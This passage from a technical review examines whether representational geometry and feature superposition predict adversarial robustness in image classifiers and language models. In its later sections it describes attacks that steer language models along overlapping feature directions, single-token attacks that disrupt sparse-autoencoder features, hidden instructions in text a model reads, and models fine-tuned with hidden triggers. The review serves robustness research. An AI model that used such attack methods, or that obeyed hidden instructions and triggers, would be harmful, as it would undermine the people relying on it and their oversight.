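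In *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022) added CIFAR-10 and tried a range of exponents instead of only 1. For each network, they chose an attack strong enough to roughly halve its clean accuracy.

| Network and data | Best exponent for clean accuracy | Best exponent under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | about 3 | higher was better |
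| Three hidden layers, MNIST | 2.4 to 3 | about 2 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | lower was generally better | no clear peak |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | below 1 | about 3 |

No network with a clear trend was most robust at an exponent of 1. This contradicts the idea that the brain's spectrum is optimal, but not the theory, which only sets a minimum exponent. That minimum could be well above 1 for MNIST if digit images vary in just a few dimensions.

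Robustness depended on more than the exponent. In the network with one hidden layer, a stronger penalty generally gave more robustness than a weaker one, although the main difference Gerum and colleagues report in the spectra is that the stronger penalty reached its target earlier in training.

The attacks in both papers may also have been weak. In both formulas, each PGD step adds 0.01 times the gradient itself, not its sign. Moving a pixel by 0.05 in 40 steps therefore requires an average gradient of 0.125 at that pixel, and gradients can be far smaller when a network is confident. A penalty that only made the gradients smaller would then look like a defence. The fast gradient sign method doesn't depend on the gradient's size and gave similar results, but it takes only one step. The PGD attacks may have used the sign even though the formulas omit it. A test with AutoAttack would show whether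 the networks only seemed robust because the attacks were weak.

### Spectra of ImageNet networks

A diagnostic should also work on networks that were not trained to have a particular spectrum. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) measured the exponent in 40 ImageNet networks, 14 of them trained to be robust. Between two networks of the same architecture, the robust one generally had the higher exponent, as the theory predicts.

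Across all 40 networks, the correlation between the exponent and accuracy under attack was only 0.36, or 13% of the variance. Kong and colleagues took the exponent from the layer that best predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex, and the correlation did not hold up when they made these predictions with a different regression method.

In the two architectures examined layer by layer, even the robust networks had exponents far below 1. According to the theory, such a spectrum would be pathological in an infinitely wide network, but these networks still have some robustness. Robust networks also don't differ from ordinary ones in a consistent way. Robust ImageNet networks concentrate their variance in slightly fewer directions than ordinary ones, while the more robust MNIST network of Nassar and colleagues spread its variance over more. The exponents alone are therefore not enough to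 tell which of two unfamiliar networks is more robust.

A recent theoretical result gives reason to doubt that the spectrum has anything to do with robustness in the brain. In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) prove that a large population of neurons can represent its input well even when its responses are highly sensitive to small changes. They explain the 1/*n* spectrum as a compromise between energy use and coding efficiency. Their analysis covers how much information the responses carry, not whether a classifier reading them can withstand an attack.

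### Clouds of representations

Another group of measures describes the cloud of points that a class forms in a layer, called a class manifold. One of these measures is capacity. Suppose we divide the classes at random into two groups and look for a flat boundary that separates them. Capacity is the largest number of classes per dimension for which such a boundary exists for most divisions. A layer with 100 dimensions and a capacity of 0.1 can separate about ten classes in this way.

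Capacity depends on the size and shape of the clouds. The radius *R* measures how far a cloud extends, and the dimension *D* measures how many directions it extends in. Both give most weight to the parts of the cloud that determine where the boundary has to go. Their combination $q = R\sqrt{D}$ is the cloud's width. If the radius is small and the centres of the clouds lie in random positions, then

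$$\frac{1}{\text{capacity}} \approx \int_{-\infty}^{q} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(q - t)^2 \, dt$$

Single points have a width of 0 and a capacity of 2. Capacity drops to 0.52 for clouds with a width of 1 and to 0.10 for clouds with a width of 3. It also falls when the centres of the clouds lie in similar directions.

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), Dapello, Feather and colleagues applied these measures to four versions of ResNet-50 for ImageNet. One had ordinary training and one had adversarial training with a budget of 4/255. The other two, called VOneNets, began with fixed filters that imitate the primate visual cortex, followed by random noise. Dapello and colleagues attacked images from 50 classes with PGD at budgets of up to 1/255 and measured the clouds that the attacked images formed.

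The attacks widened the clouds most in the ordinary network, less in the VOneNets, and least in the adversarially trained network. Across the four networks and three attack strengths (one of them zero), capacity in the last layer before classification correlated with accuracy at 0.89.

Capacity closely matches robust accuracy, but that doesn't make it a useful predictor. Capacity measures how well a flat boundary can separate the classes, and the network's final layer classifies with flat boundaries, so the two measurements should be similar when taken on the same attacked images. Computing capacity on those images also requires running the attack first, and anyone who has done that can measure robust accuracy directly.

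The measures are more informative about how each network resists an attack. Dapello and colleagues took 100 images, made 50 attacked versions of each at a budget of 8/255, and tracked the cloud of representations these versions formed at each layer. The cloud's width stayed roughly stable across layers in the adversarially trained network but grew in the ordinary network and the VOneNets. The VOneNets were still more robust than the ordinary network in these tests, so a wide cloud around an image is not a reliable sign of fragility.

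### Noise inside the network

The VOneNets seem to get their robustness in another way. Because of the noise, a clean image produces a different representation each time, so it has a cloud of representations. If an attack is small enough, the attacked image's cloud overlaps with the clean image's, and later layers can't reliably distinguish them.

Dapello and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to separate the two clouds for the same image. The classifier did worse as the attacks became smaller or the noise became stronger. Too much noise also mixed the classes together. In a smaller network for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack changed in a more complicated way.

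The noise has to be large enough to mask the attack's combined effect on all units. Suppose 10,000 units each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker shifts each unit by 0.1. The shift is hard to detect in any single unit. But suppose a unit in the next layer weights each input by 0.01, with signs that match the shifts. Its total input then shifts by 10, while the noise in that input has a standard deviation of only 1.

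Noise also made a network that recognizes spoken words more robust. At one attack strength, its accuracy was only slightly below that of an adversarially trained network. When Dapello and colleagues trained it with noise but turned the noise off for the attack and the test, the network kept part of this added robustness. The clouds around its inputs then resembled those in the adversarially trained network. This suggests that training with noise changes the later layers, and that random gradients during the attack don't explain the whole effect.

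It is uncertain how robust the VOneNets are. Hoak, Li and McDaniel left all seven VOne models out of a large comparison in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* because AutoAttack failed to run on them. This failure is not evidence for or against robustness, but they attribute it to altered or masked gradients and suspect that earlier studies overestimated how robust the models are. Dapello and colleagues had averaged each gradient over eight random draws when measuring accuracy. They found that more averaging made no significant difference and that stronger attacks eventually reduced accuracy to zero. These are good signs, but several broken defences had passed similar checks.

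### Similarity to brains and to other networks

People are not fooled by changes they can't see, so a network that processes images as people do might be more robust. Kong and colleagues found support for this when they used the activations of each of their 40 ImageNet networks to predict the responses of 166 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two macaques. Networks that predicted these responses better tended to be more accurate under attack, with a correlation of 0.77.

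This is the strongest correlation in any of these comparisons of many networks, and Kong and colleagues report that it agrees with earlier work on a slightly different set of networks and other recordings. But 14 of their networks were trained for robustness. If such training improves both robustness and the match to the visual cortex, the two will correlate even if the match doesn't predict robustness among networks trained the same way.

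Both could improve because robust networks are less sensitive to fine detail. Kong and colleagues showed networks stripes of different widths and found that many units in ordinary networks responded most to the finest stripes. Robust networks had fewer such units, and the widths their units responded to most were closer to those for macaque neurons.

Hoak and colleagues looked at 144 networks and 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library for comparing networks with biological vision. Some benchmarks compare activations with brain recordings, some compare a network's behaviour with people's, and some measure accuracy on difficult images. They averaged the scores within each group and checked how much of the variation in accuracy under AutoAttack each average explained.

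| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Match to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on vision tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The averages explain little of the variation in robustness, and less as the attack gets stronger. At the two smaller attack budgets, accuracy on vision tasks explains more than similarity to brains or people does.

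Individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. At the largest budget, robust networks tended to resemble the brain more in their responses to textures and to rely more on shape when shape and texture conflicted. Hoak and colleagues call some of these benchmarks strong predictors, but the scale on their chart of correlations runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so the relationships are probably moderate. They also picked the best of 105 benchmarks after seeing the results. Chance alone would make about five of the correlations significant at the usual 0.05 level, so the best ones need testing on new networks.

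Robust networks may also become more like each other. When Hoak and colleagues placed the networks on a two-dimensional map according to their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster, while many fragile ones were scattered. They infer that networks can be fragile in many ways but robust in only a narrow range of ways.

This evidence is indirect. Two networks can have similar scores and still represent images differently. The robust networks might also form a cluster because they share an architecture or a training method. The map was made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar points together but can distort larger distances. A more direct approach would compare the activations of separately trained robust networks on the same images, for example with centered kernel alignment, which measures whether images that are similar in one network's representation are also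 similar in the other's.

### A disagreement between geometry and accuracy

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, report that geometry and accuracy can rank the same defences in opposite orders. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Three networks had ordinary training, and the other 45 trained against one of three attacks at one of five budgets. Ismalej and colleagues then attacked the networks and compared clean and attacked representations in the last hidden layer with three measures:

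- Normalized displacement is the average distance between an image's clean and attacked representations, divided by the median distance between two clean images.
- Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among the ten nearest clean images.
- Maximum mean discrepancy measures how different the clean and attacked clouds are as a whole, without matching individual images.

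If an attack moves representations by 3 on average, and the representations of two clean images are typically 30 apart, the normalized displacement is 0.1. Dividing by the typical distance makes the measure independent of the scale of the activations.

All three attacks take a single step along the gradient *g*, and they differ only in how they scale it:

$$\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

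The first is the fast gradient sign method, or sign attack, and the second is an L2 attack. Ismalej and colleagues call the third an L-infinity attack, but the sign attack also has an L-infinity budget, so "max-scaled attack" is a clearer name.

When each network was tested on the attack it had trained against, the max-scaled networks seemed the most robust. At a budget of 16/255 (1.0 for L2), they lost about 9 points of accuracy, compared with 19 for the sign networks and 22 for the L2 networks. But averaged over all three attacks, the max-scaled networks had the largest displacement and the lowest neighbour recovery. The sign networks had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery.

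Most of this reversal comes from testing with attacks of unequal strength. The max-scaled attack moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by the full ε. Suppose one pixel has a gradient of 1 and the other 783 have gradients of 0.1. The sign attack moves every pixel by ε and raises the loss by about 79ε. The max-scaled attack moves the other pixels by only 0.1ε each and raises the loss by about 9ε. In the experiment, at a budget of 8/255, the max-scaled changes had about a quarter of the L2 length of the sign changes. They lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 23.2 for the sign attack.

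The max-scaled networks were therefore trained against a weak attack and then evaluated on an easy test. Ismalej and colleagues also publish every network's accuracy under every attack, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the results at 16/255.

| Training | Sign attack | L2 attack | Max-scaled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
| Against the sign attack | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
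| Against the L2 attack | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| Against the max-scaled attack | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |

The max-scaled networks are the least accurate defended networks in every column, and also at 8/255 and 32/255. So when all networks are given the same attack, accuracy and geometry both point to the same defence as weakest. Ismalej and colleagues partly concede this. They write that equal values of ε made the test harder for some networks than others, and suggest that future work match the actual size of the changes.

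A smaller disagreement between displacement and accuracy remains. Under the sign attack at 32/255, training against the max-scaled attack reduced displacement by 28% compared with an ordinary network, but reduced the loss of accuracy by only 16%. Training against the sign attack reduced displacement by 50% and the loss of accuracy by 62%. The two need not change in proportion, because displacement measures how far a representation moves, but not whether it moves towards a decision boundary or how close that boundary is.

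The measures also depend on the space in which they are computed. Ismalej and colleagues computed their main results after compressing the representations to three dimensions with M-PHATE, a method that builds a graph of the data. For max-scaled networks under their own attack at 16/255, neighbour recovery was 84% in the compressed space but 100% in the original activations, so some of the apparent disruption comes from the compression.

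Relying on single-step attacks is another weakness. At 32/255, the sign networks kept 53% accuracy under the sign attack but only 39% under the L2 attack, even though the L2 changes were little more than half as long. Ordinary networks lost more accuracy under the sign attack. The sign networks had probably adapted to the sign attack without becoming equally robust to others, and PGD might lower their accuracy further. Their small displacement could be misleading for the same reason.

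### Predictions for new networks

None of these studies fixed a rule on one set of networks and then used it to predict robust accuracy on another. The match to macaque visual cortex comes closest to this, since similar correlations appeared in two overlapping sets of networks. But measuring it requires recordings from monkeys, and the average match to brain recordings explained less than 10% of the variation in robust accuracy across Hoak and colleagues' larger set.

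Displacement separated defended from undefended networks in all 45 of Ismalej and colleagues' comparisons. It may not do so for a defence that masks gradients, such as the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. If the attack stalls, the representations hardly move, and even a fragile network looks stable. Capacity and neighbour recovery would be misleading in the same way, because they also depend on attacked images.

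In a convincing test, researchers would choose the measure and the layer in advance, then use them to predict robust accuracy for architectures and training methods that did not inform that choice. The new networks should include some broken defences, such as k-winners-take-all, and AutoAttack and adaptive attacks should provide the true ranking. The measure would also have to predict robustness better than knowing whether a network had adversarial training, because that training probably accounts for much of the correlation in mixed sets of networks like Kong and colleagues'.

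## Does the link hold in language models?

Only part of the link has been tested in language models. In two small models, pushing the activations along one feature's direction shifts the output towards other features with overlapping directions. Using overlaps found in small models to influence larger ones has worked only slightly better than using random words. None of these studies compares models with different amounts of superposition, so they don't show whether superposition makes a language model easier to attack.

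### What changes with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they can brighten a pixel by 1%. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that gradient attacks don't work directly on text, because splitting it into tokens isn't differentiable.

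Researchers therefore measure attack budgets in two ways. Some count the tokens that the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Others measure how much the attacker changes the embeddings, which are the vectors that the model looks up for its input tokens, or the activations of a later layer. Both are continuous, so PGD works on them as it does on images.

Attacks can be limited by the number of text edits or by the size of the change to the embeddings, but both limits have drawbacks. Replacing "now" with "not" is a single edit, but it can reverse a sentence's meaning and so change the correct answer. A small change to the embeddings may not correspond to any text, so a model can fail a test of this kind on inputs that nobody could type.

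The interference mechanism relies on many small changes adding up, but replacing a token is not a small, adjustable change. An attacker can still choose among many tokens at each position and might find a combination whose effects add up, so it's hard to say in advance how much protection discrete inputs give.

Overlap is unavoidable at the output, where the model scores each token by projecting its final activations onto that token's direction. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of over 128,000 tokens, or about 31 tokens per dimension. If all the directions have length one, the typical overlap between two of them must be at least 0.015. Each such overlap is tiny, but every token has more than 128,000 of them.

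The overlap doesn't by itself make Llama vulnerable. Some of it is probably useful, since tokens with similar meanings should get similar scores. Stevinson and colleagues also ran their attacks on artificial tasks and image classifiers, not on language models.

### Pushing along an overlapping direction

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions affect each other. They used two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, with existing sparse autoencoders of 32,768 features each. They measured overlap as the cosine similarity between two features' directions. To measure similarity in meaning, they had one language model describe each feature in words and another turn the descriptions into vectors, then compared the vectors.

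The researchers chose 180 target features in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2-Small. While the model completed a sentence, they added a multiple of another feature's direction to its activations and checked whether the predicted tokens moved towards those associated with the target. The shift was larger when the two directions overlapped more, even after controlling for similarity in meaning. This effect was much weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M.

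Part of this result follows from the geometry. If two directions have an overlap of 0.4, moving the activations by 10 along one shifts the readout of the other by 4. The experiment also shows that later layers pass some of this shift on to the output. Gong and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each direction and kept the best result, which makes even random directions look somewhat effective. The comparison with random directions therefore matters more than the size of the shift.

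It is also unclear whether the features were unrelated. In one example, pushing Pythia-70M along a feature for certain surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points and "London" by 1.2 after "In the next week, we will go to", but both words are also surnames.

Gong and colleagues used two language models to check 459,229 pairs of strongly overlapping features with dissimilar descriptions for connections that the descriptions missed. At least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of the pairs. One pair combined a feature for playing cards with a feature for authors of economic studies, and Card is also an author's name. In a separate test, a language model compared overlapping pairs with pairs that had equally dissimilar descriptions but little overlap. It picked the overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. So overlap sometimes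 reflects such a connection, although most of the pairs remain unexplained.

Another method used a gradient computed from the token that activates a feature most, instead of the feature's direction, and had roughly ten times the effect. This result is weaker evidence for interference, because the effect hardly depended on how much the features overlapped, and the target feature's own gradient worked less well than the gradients of other features. Language models may simply be sensitive to pushes in many directions.

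Gong and colleagues also changed the activity of single neurons. Amplifying a neuron tended to shift the output more if the neuron was strongly connected to many features. Amplifying neurons connected to more than 500 features had a very large effect, but silencing them had less effect than silencing neurons with fewer connections. This experiment doesn't isolate interference either, since a neuron with many strong connections could have a large influence even if all the features were at right angles to each other.

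### Do the same overlaps work in other models?

In toy classifiers, attacks transferred well between networks that arranged their features similarly. Gong and colleagues tested a related idea on three larger models. They used the two small models to find tokens that activate features overlapping with a type of word, such as place names. They then added these tokens to the larger models' prompts and measured how often words of that type entered the 30 most likely next tokens.

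The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was with strongly overlapping tokens than with random ones. Success rates with random tokens ranged from 7% to 42%.

| Type of word | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Numbers | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Science | +2.1 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| People | +2.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Animals | +1.9 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
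| Emotions | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5 |
| Colours | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Times | −0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

The overlapping tokens did better than random ones in 20 of 24 cases, but the average gain was only 1.5 points. Gong and colleagues consider the transfer strong only for locations, numbers and science. Text directly related to the target usually had a much larger effect. For locations in Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate was 37.2% with related text, 28.2% with overlapping tokens and 24.5% with random tokens.

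Shared overlaps are also a doubtful explanation for the gains. If interference caused the effect, it should be most reliable in the two small models, where Gong and colleagues had measured the overlaps, but overlapping tokens beat random ones in only 9 of 16 cases there. The random tokens were those left over after the selection, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how common the words are.

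Gong and colleagues had more success when they changed the larger models' activations directly. After tuning the strength of the change, they could raise words of the desired type, such as locations or emotions, in the predictions over 95% of the time. But this requires access to the model's internals, and they don't report how well random directions would have done with the same tuning.

These changes also affected other abilities. At a quarter of the original strength, 149 of 174 location directions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The average loss was 2.77%, from a baseline of 77.2%.

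Overlap may also matter when a model's weights change. Shi and colleagues describe work by Minegishi and colleagues (2026) on fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task. In that account, strengthening one feature also strengthens others with overlapping directions, which could explain why training on a narrow task sometimes causes harmful behaviour elsewhere. In Gemma-2 2B, removing the half of a training set closest to harmful features reduced the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random helped less, but filtering with a language model worked about as well as filtering by features. This is some of the better evidence that overlap affects behaviour in language models, but it concerns training data, not attacks on the input.

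### Are autoencoder features stable under attack?

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the active features change when an attacker replaces or adds a single token. The experiments used autoencoders for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3 8B, and texts of 5 to 30 tokens. The main measure is the share of the most active features that the original and changed texts have in common. If 12 of the 50 most active features stay in the top 50, the share is 24%.

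One adversarial token reduced this share to roughly 20–30%. When the attack instead tried to match the features of an unrelated text, it nearly doubled the share of features in common with that text. Attacks on individual features succeeded more than 60% of the time in most settings, and about 90% of the time when the goal was to switch a feature off. They consistently failed to switch on the least active features, probably because some autoencoder features never activate on any input.

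Li and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders are fragile, while the language models' own activations barely change. They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one broad property from the model's activations, such as whether a text is positive. After the attack, the probes missed the property only 0 to 4.5 percentage points more often.

This comparison is uneven because a probe tracks one broad property, while the autoencoder tracks many details. A review can stay positive while a new word changes what it is about, and a good autoencoder's features should reflect that change. In a headline of five to ten tokens, one token is also a large part of the text. A fairer test would train the same probe on the autoencoder's features, or measure how far the model's activations moved. Li and colleagues explain that some attacks work better in deeper layers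 because small input changes can alter the model's activations disproportionately. This explanation fits poorly with their conclusion.

The test with synonyms is more convincing. Replacing one word with a synonym should hardly change a text's meaning, but only 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same. However, the replacements never switched on or off the individual features selected for testing, which were the most and least active ones. So most of the change is probably among features of middling strength, which can easily cross the cut-off. Networks with k-winners-take-all have a similar problem when two units have nearly equal values.

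Larger dictionaries were slightly less stable. The share fell from 73.4% to 70.9% in Gemma 2 2B when the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 65,000 features, and from 71.5% to 68.7% in Gemma 2 9B when it grew from 16,000 to 131,000. These drops would make sense if more crowded features were easier to confuse, but they are small.

Autoencoder instability, rather than interference in the network, could also explain some of the increase in active features that Gorton and Lewis found in an attacked image classifier, ResNet-18. Instability might contribute less there because their attack targeted the classifier, whereas Li and colleagues attacked the autoencoder's features directly.

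### The geometry under attack and after training

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) examined how adversarial inputs change the overall shape of a language model's activations. They used persistent homology, which grows a ball around each point and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and close. In six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, adversarial inputs replaced many small structures with fewer, larger ones. They found the same pattern for instructions hidden in the text a model reads and for models fine-tuned to contain a hidden trigger.

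This result and the rise in active features in ResNet-18 come from different kinds of measurement, although they look like opposites. Persistent homology depends on the distances between activation vectors and doesn't identify feature directions, so the activations could form fewer clusters whether their features overlap more or less.

Training against attacks can also take place inside the model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) defines latent adversarial training as a version of the usual min-max problem in which the attacker changes the activations $H_l(x)$ of layer *l*:

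$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\tilde{H} \in B(H_l(x),\, \varepsilon)} \ell\left(f_\theta(x; \tilde{H}), y\right) \right]$$

Here *B* contains all activations within ε of the original ones, and $f_\theta(x; \tilde{H})$ is the model's output when $\tilde{H}$ replaces them.

This kind of budget is hard to compare with a number of edits. If replacing one word moves the activations by 5, training with a budget of 1 doesn't cover that edit. The model could also weaken the training attacks just by enlarging its activations, since the same ε would then be a smaller relative change.

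Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that Llama 2 7B represented refusal in a more concentrated form after latent adversarial training. This doesn't test the prediction that adversarial training reduces overlap between features, because a more concentrated representation of refusal could overlap with other features either more or less than before.

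### Claims that still need tests

The robustness evidence that Shi and colleagues review comes from toy models and image classifiers. They found no method that reduces superposition while preserving a model's capabilities. The table compares the main claims with the evidence from the language-model studies above.

| Claim from toy models or image classifiers | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
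| Changing one feature affects others with overlapping directions | supported in two small models by Gong and colleagues |
| Attacks transfer because networks share the same overlaps | small gains over random tokens, cause uncertain |
| Output overlaps predict which other outputs an attack changes | not tested |
| More superposition means lower accuracy under attack | not tested |
| Adversarial training reduces overlap | changed geometry for one behaviour, overlap not measured |
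| Class separation, sparse activations or pruning affect robustness | not tested |

The claim about output overlaps would be the easiest to test, because a language model's output directions are known. Researchers could change the embeddings until the model predicts a different token, then check whether the other tokens' scores shift as expected from the overlaps. As with image classifiers, a match would describe the attack without proving that overlap made it possible.

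Researchers could test that by training several small language models of the same width with different amounts of superposition, then attacking each with the same number of edits. If they used weight decay to vary superposition, they would have to measure the overlap in each model, because weight decay can either raise or lower it.
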